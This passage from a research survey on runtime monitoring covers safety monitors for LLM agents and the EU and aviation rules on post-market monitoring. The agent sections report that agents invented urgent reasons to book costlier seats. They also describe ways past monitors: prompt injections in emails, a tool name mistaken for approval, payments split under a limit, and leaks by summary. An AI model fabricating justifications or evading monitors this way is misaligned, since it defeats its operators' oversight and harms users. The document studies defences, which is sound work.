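Blocking a call does not show the agent what to do instead, and some agents propose the same forbidden call repeatedly. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that also suggests a next step. A language model translates a company's manual into temporal-logic rules. The system then treats each task as a game between the agent and its environment, and works out which calls can still lead to a permitted outcome. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, as the manual requires, the monitor blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. It also prevents the agent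 from finishing until every required step is done.

In an airline test, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. In a retail test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose only from 23% to 26%.

### Rules can use only what the log contains

Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded runs instead of writing rules for one application. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. The rules flagged 70% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). The team concludes that the rules are suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking tool calls automatically.

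The main problem was that AgentDojo's logs cannot contain approvals, because the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore becomes "no payment", and the monitor flags legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones. Approvals do appear in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

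A monitor can also mistake a tool call for an approval. In one recorded attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted data. The monitor counted the first call as an approval because of the tool's name, and raised no alarm. A real system should accept only approvals that come from the user.

A more specific rule made better use of the log by flagging a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. In the banking runs, this reduced the false alarm rate from 44% to 24%, but the detection rate also fell, from 79% to 70%. Only 25 of the banking runs were harmless, but the false alarm rate also fell in a pooled set of 700 runs from many models.

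Xiao and colleagues used a similar idea on AgentDojo. Their monitor blocked a call if its target came from a tool's output, had not been mentioned by the user, and was not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. For GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by less than one percentage point. The check took 0.16 milliseconds per call. However, the list came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which no monitor would have in real use.

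Both teams replayed old recordings. A replay shows which call the monitor would have blocked, but not whether the agent would then have found a permitted way to finish the task or tried something worse.

### Language models as monitors

Instead of writing formal rules, engineers can give a second language model the policy, the log and the proposed call, and ask it whether to allow the call. This model can read free text and interpret a policy that nobody has formalised. But it can be wrong, and its answer can vary between attempts, so the evaluation in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) runs every such check five times on each recorded case.

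Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks were permitted by the written procedures and others were forbidden. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
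| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Formal rules | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The language-model monitor blocked as many forbidden tasks as the rules did, but it also prevented most of the permitted ones. It did worst on long procedures. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, the agent completed only 6% of the permitted tasks under this monitor, compared with all of them under the rules.

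This test favours rules, because the benchmark's procedures are already precise lists of conditions. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for their system. But Anand and colleagues found something similar. With Gemma 4 as the agent, they measured the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts. In a domain called Operations, that share was 51% without a monitor, 62% with AgentSpec rules, 28% with DynaGuard (a language model trained to judge whether actions follow a policy) and 72% with their own system. In a retail domain, it was 16% without a monitor, 19% with either AgentSpec or DynaGuard, and 40% with their own system.

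Formal rules make a different kind of error. Xiao and colleagues applied their rules to recorded customer-service runs by 23 models. For 19 of the models, the rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs. But the rules missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs, almost entirely because no rule covered what the agent had done, so reading the log more accurately would hardly have helped.

The choice of rules can matter more than the choice between rules and language models. R-Judge is a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. The five general rules by Kekatos and colleagues detected 24% of the unsafe runs, with a false alarm rate of 16%. The rules that Xiao and colleagues derived from R-Judge's own list of risks detected 87%, and 97% of their alarms were correct. They scored 92% on a measure that combines these two results, compared with 74% for GPT-4o as a judge.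 A more elaborate language-model judge, which looked up similar past cases, did better than the rules.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code or cheating on a task. Most models that missed less misbehaviour raised more false alarms. The team then trained a small model on about 154,000 further examples. It improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples, and not reliably on new kinds. The examples were answers, code and reasoning rather than logs of tool calls, so the error rates may not apply to agents. However, an agent's monitor will also meet misbehaviour that was missing from its training data.

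Language-model monitors can be fast enough for many uses. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one designed for commercial use that answered 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds, although the slowest 1% took longer under heavy load. The paper also warns that the share of calls a monitor blocks is not an error rate, because someone still has to check which blocks were right.

However, a monitor that needs little computation can be useless. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports on a rule-based monitor that took a median of seven microseconds per run. In one test, it withheld the agent's answer on 186 tasks, and 100 of those answers would have been wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

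Engineers can also combine the approaches by having a language model write the rules once and conventional software enforce them on every call. *VIGIL* (2026) handles enforcement without a language model, using a solver that checks temporal rules over the whole run and identifies the call that broke them. Writing the rules is less dependable than enforcing them. Anand and colleagues found that their method needs a strong language model to write the rules, and that even rules that pass all its tests may not capture the whole manual. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating language models as assistants whose specifications need independent checks.

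The combined approach still needs some judgement during operation when a tool returns free text. In MENTOR, a language model reduces such text to one of a few labels, such as "at least 500 kilometres", and the rules use the label. This labelling costs between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model used for this step.

### What rules for agents cannot capture

A tool call can do harm even if the rules permit it. For example, an agent may satisfy a rule about recipients by emailing a colleague listed in the company directory, but the message may contain a false accusation. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the cases in STAC, a set of 483 attacks, involve harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result, which rules about the structure of calls do not cover. In the AgentDojo test by Xiao and colleagues, 82% of the attacks that got past the rules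 involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only made the agent give the user a bad answer. The other 18% used calls with legitimate values, so the monitor did not flag them.

Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable alone. If a rule limits each payment to $1,000, an agent can still make ten payments of $900. A running total would catch this, but only if someone had anticipated the problem. The STAC attacks consist of calls that look ordinary one at a time, and 136 of the attacks ended in an action that none of the five general rules covered, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter. Information is harder to track than money. An agent might read a confidential salary list, summarise it and send the summary to an outsider. A monitor that looks for copied values could miss this, because the summary need not repeat any of the original text.

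Other goals are too vague for a rule. Mirto and colleagues, who mapped research on validating agents, give "act helpfully" and "escalate appropriately" as examples. Formalising a vague requirement can also produce a rule that is far too strict. When Wang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o1 model for a rule against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, the resulting rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

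The following examples range from rules that a monitor can settle to goals that it cannot:

| Requirement | What the monitor must know | Can a formal rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $1,000 | The amount in the call | Yes |
| No payment without the user's approval | The call and earlier approvals | Yes, if the log records approvals reliably |
| No more than $1,000 a day in total | All of the day's payments | Yes, if every payment passes through the monitor |
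| No confidential information in emails | What the text reveals | Only in part, for example for exact copies |
| Business class only for urgent trips | Whether the trip is really urgent | Not without someone's judgement |
| Act helpfully | What the user would want | No |

The business-class rule comes from the travel manual that Anand and colleagues use as an example. Without a monitor, agents often invented an urgent reason and booked the more expensive seat. MENTOR prevents this by taking the reason from the user's request instead of from the agent. But the formal rule relies on a language model to determine whether the request contains an urgent reason, just as the traffic-light rule for cars relied on a neural network.

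## Do research incentives and safety rules explain the gap?

Incentives and divided research communities probably explain part of the gap between testing and monitoring, although nobody has measured how much. Safety rules explain little of it so far. Many of the rules for learned components are unfinished or not yet in force, and they mostly call for fleet-level monitoring, in which companies track performance across many cases.

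The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. An explanation counts here as documented if a source gives direct evidence for it, plausible if it fits the known facts but nobody has tested it, and unsupported if the evidence is missing or points against it.

### Failures are easy to count

A researcher with a new test generator can download a public neural network and a public image collection, run the generator overnight and report how many mistakes it found. For a monitor, the most convincing result would be its detection rate on real roads. Measuring that rate requires labelled recordings from many vehicles, and the companies that run the vehicles hold the recordings.

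However, most researchers score monitors on public image collections or in simulators, so they can publish without operational data. Limited access to that data is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of papers. It may help explain why so few researchers evaluate monitors in live operation, and so why the evidence about monitors is weak, but testing research has about as few industrial evaluations.

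Competitions and shared benchmarks could also attract researchers to a subject, because they supply a ready-made task and a score. Test generation for self-driving cars has had a competition since 2021, as part of an annual contest for testing tools. Entrants generate virtual roads that make a simulated car leave its lane. Runtime verification had a competition earlier, from 2014 to 2016, but its entrants monitored conventional programs and recorded traces, so it did little for research on monitoring neural networks.

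Machine-learning researchers have many public benchmarks for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. These usually score a monitor on how well it flags unfamiliar images, which is a poor substitute for catching wrong predictions. So benchmarks may have led monitoring researchers to work on the wrong problem without reducing the amount of research they do. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* proposes new competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems and metrics, to help researchers from different communities share ideas. Competitions could plausibly affect the gap, but no study has compared research before and after one began.

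The same report argues that the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into money, and that governments should therefore fund academic research on it. This may be true, but it applies to safety testing as much as to safety monitoring, so it can't explain a difference between them. The many tool websites in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review also show that companies sell a good deal of fleet-level monitoring, so at least that kind of monitoring has commercial value.

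Public funders have also paid attention to monitoring. The US National Science Foundation set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and selected projects in 2023 and 2024. *Science of Safe AI*, a workshop report, gives the need to monitor autonomous systems for anomalous or unsafe behaviour as one reason for the programme. It also records that workshop participants identified a technical limit on runtime monitoring, the lack of ground truth during operation.

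### What engineers said about specifying monitors

The most direct evidence on practical obstacles comes from Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), who interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight worked in industry, in roles such as developer, requirements engineer and functional safety manager. The other two were academics who had previously worked with learned components in industry. The five companies were a telecommunications company, a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a firm that optimises neural networks for small connected devices.

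The team sorted the answers into 17 challenges and discussed the preliminary themes with 13 researchers, three of whom had also been interviewees. Most of the challenges concern monitors, and they include these obstacles:

- **Closed components.** Four interviewees could see only what went into a network and what came out. One of them, an automated-driving engineer, could not tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution, and said that a supplier would not reveal the details.
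- **Unclear alarm conditions.** Five interviewees had trouble choosing what to measure and where to set the limits. They considered confidence important but did not know how it related to correct behaviour.
- **Limited computing power.** Car computers have little memory and processing time to spare, so a monitor can delay the functions it is supposed to protect.
- **Lost detections.** A monitor that gives a second opinion also rejects some correct detections, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did.
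- **Unsuitable standards.** ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware. For software it prescribes a development process instead, and one interviewee pointed out that it gives no failure rates.

The first obstacle, secrecy, rules out activation monitors. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid restrictive secrecy, and they knew of no earlier study of how it affects monitoring. But an academic can avoid the problem by using a public network, so secrecy hinders companies more than it hinders research.

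Because existing standards don't fit learned components, companies often base their safety case on a conventional monitor around the network. One interviewee objected that this moves responsibility for safety from the network to the monitor, when the two should share it. Engineers must also show that the network cannot interfere with the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory. Unsuitable standards make monitors harder to specify but make industry more dependent on them, which should increase the demand for research.

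Heyn and colleagues suggest dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor. A monitor with fewer duties could run faster and restrict the network less. But safety requirements on the network might lead to new requirements on its training data, which the interviewees also found hard to write. One asked how many images should show darkness, rain or snow, and another asked what "varying weather conditions" meant.

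These interviews document real obstacles to building monitors, but they are weaker evidence about the research gap. The sample was small, and contacts at the companies suggested the interviewees. Five of the eight quotations in the results on monitors come from the same automated-driving engineer. More of the coded statements were about training data (117) than about monitors (77). The study was about specifying data and monitors, so it does not show whether engineers find monitoring harder than testing or why academics prefer one to the other. The obstacles may discourage research, but Heyn and colleagues did not investigate this.

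### Separate research communities

Several publications describe the relevant research as divided. *Science of Safe AI* says AI safety needs ideas from four research communities: human-AI interaction, machine-learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. Software testing is not on the list, although the workshop discussed testing. Most researchers funded by the National Science Foundation's programme came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so the organisers invited machine-learning theorists and language researchers to add other perspectives.

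Mirto and colleagues divide the literature differently but reach a similar conclusion. They describe five partly disconnected bodies of work and treat conventional software testing and runtime assurance as separate ones. The other three are the evaluation of AI agents, the validation of cyber-physical systems, and regulatory guidance. Universities and companies also have different aims when they publish on monitoring. Naveed and colleagues add that this literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face.

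This division could produce an imbalance even if nobody considered monitoring unimportant. Software-testing researchers already had fuzzing, coverage measures and metamorphic relations, and they adapted all three to neural networks. Formal-methods researchers had temporal-logic monitors, but these need a specification, and nobody can write one for a pedestrian detector. Machine-learning researchers treated monitoring as the problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs. Engineers who run learned components as a service built dashboards to track drift and described them in blogs and product documentation.

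The division is well documented, and it explains part of the apparent gap, because the database search for the 2020 mapping covered only software-engineering publications. The division plausibly also reduces useful monitoring research, because some problems don't belong fully to either field. For example, a monitor that ignores harmless errors needs the skills of both safety engineers and machine-learning researchers, and Ferreira and colleagues called this approach largely unexplored.

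### What the EU AI Act requires after release

Article 72 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a post-market monitoring system. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, providers must collect data on how their systems perform in real use, review the data and use the results in their risk management.

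This is fleet-level monitoring. For example, a company that sells a driverless forklift with a learned pedestrian detector might review missed pedestrians and false alarms from all its forklifts every month, and retrain the detector when the figures get worse. The company could probably satisfy a duty of this kind without fitting any forklift with a monitor that stops it when the detector fails.

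The Act's separate requirement for human oversight comes closer to per-case monitoring, because people must be able to notice anomalies and stop the system. But a person can't check ten images a second. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* supports both duties through logging, with separate clauses on events to record for post-market monitoring and events that help the organisation using a system to monitor its operation. A log can supply data for a monitor, but logging alone does not raise an alarm.

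The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety laws. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

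The monitoring duty in Article 72 appears to start on the new dates too, although the amendment does not explicitly postpone it. The duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk take effect on those dates. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first systems need a plan.

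The forklift now comes under a separate arrangement for machinery, in which the Commission must add AI requirements that reflect Article 72 to the machinery rules by August 2028. For aviation, the amended law requires the Commission to take account of the AI Act's technical requirements, such as accuracy, logging and human oversight, but does not mention Article 72. The law treats cars much like aircraft. So Article 72, the AI Act's best-known monitoring duty, does not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, even though cars are the main example in much of the research on monitors.

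### Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for learned components. Its September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists a proposal for detailed specifications, published in November 2025, and a draft concept paper from June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The concept paper extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the September paper lists only the first proposal.

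EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect falling performance, data drift, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Most of these are trends across many flights. For the component itself, the paper includes performance monitoring in a list with requirements, verification, robustness testing and data quality.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are preparing a standard for learned components in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee does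 not expect to publish supporting information and example uses until June 2027.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It addresses some of the gaps that interviewees had earlier described to Heyn and colleagues. It covers data, testing and safety analysis, and has a clause on measures during operation. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

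Medical device manufacturers have had surveillance duties for longer. Mirto and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 makes post-market surveillance a legal requirement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a learned component and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Because the plan covers updates, the manufacturer needs to test each new version as well as monitor it in use. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft.

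The documents differ a great deal in status and in the kind of monitoring they emphasise:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main concern after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law, but with no practical effect before December 2027 | Performance across many cases |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Law, in application | Performance and incidents across many cases |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal | Drift, falling performance and incidents |
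| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Not settled until publication |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | Safety measures during operation |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final but not binding | Safe updates |
| FDA guidance on the whole life of a device | Draft | Management of the device over time |
| ASTM F3269 | Published standard | A monitor and fallback that act during each flight |

Of these documents, ASTM F3269, the standard for unmanned aircraft, most clearly requires a monitor that can intervene in a single case. It is also the only one written specifically about runtime assurance.

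### Have the rules drawn research towards monitoring?

The AI Act does not seem to have started the growth in research on monitoring learned systems. Publications have risen since 2019, and the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The prospect of regulation may have encouraged later work, but the available reviews don't separate its effect from that of the wider growth in machine learning.

Healthcare is a better test because binding surveillance duties already apply there. Naveed and colleagues describe an earlier review of performance monitoring for medical AI that found little evidence and little practical guidance, so a legal duty had not been enough to produce a body of tested methods.

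Research on AI agents shows a similar pattern. In the mapping by Mirto and colleagues, few of the papers on regulation and audit contribute a runtime monitor. Research on regulation is mostly legal analysis and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The mapping's smallest group of papers is about whether an agent remains valid over time, the question that surveillance duties raise. Mirto and colleagues conclude that regulators have stated what evidence they expect, but the engineering research on how to produce it remains fragmented.

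Some research backed by regulators has concentrated on the period before release. EASA managed a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find practical ways of showing that a learned component meets the agency's requirements. The project, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, studied the completeness of data, performance on new data and robustness. This makes it plausible that approval rules favour testing, since an authority has to decide before the product enters service. But one project can't establish a general pattern, and *CoDANN II* is a counterexample. This joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, includes a section on runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection for a system that spots other aircraft.

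The best evidence that a rule can encourage research on per-case monitors comes from the standard F3269, which Cofer designed the taxiing aircraft's monitors to follow. But the influence went both ways, because researchers such as Nagarajan and colleagues helped to revise the standard. The broader claim that duties after deployment have drawn research towards monitoring is unsupported so far, but it is too early to reject that claim because the AI Act's duty has not yet taken practical effect.

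That duty could eventually ease the shortage of data. From December 2027, providers of many high-risk systems will have to collect evidence of how their products perform in use, which researchers need to measure detection rates. But Article 72 does not require providers to publish that evidence, so researchers will still depend on companies willing to share it.
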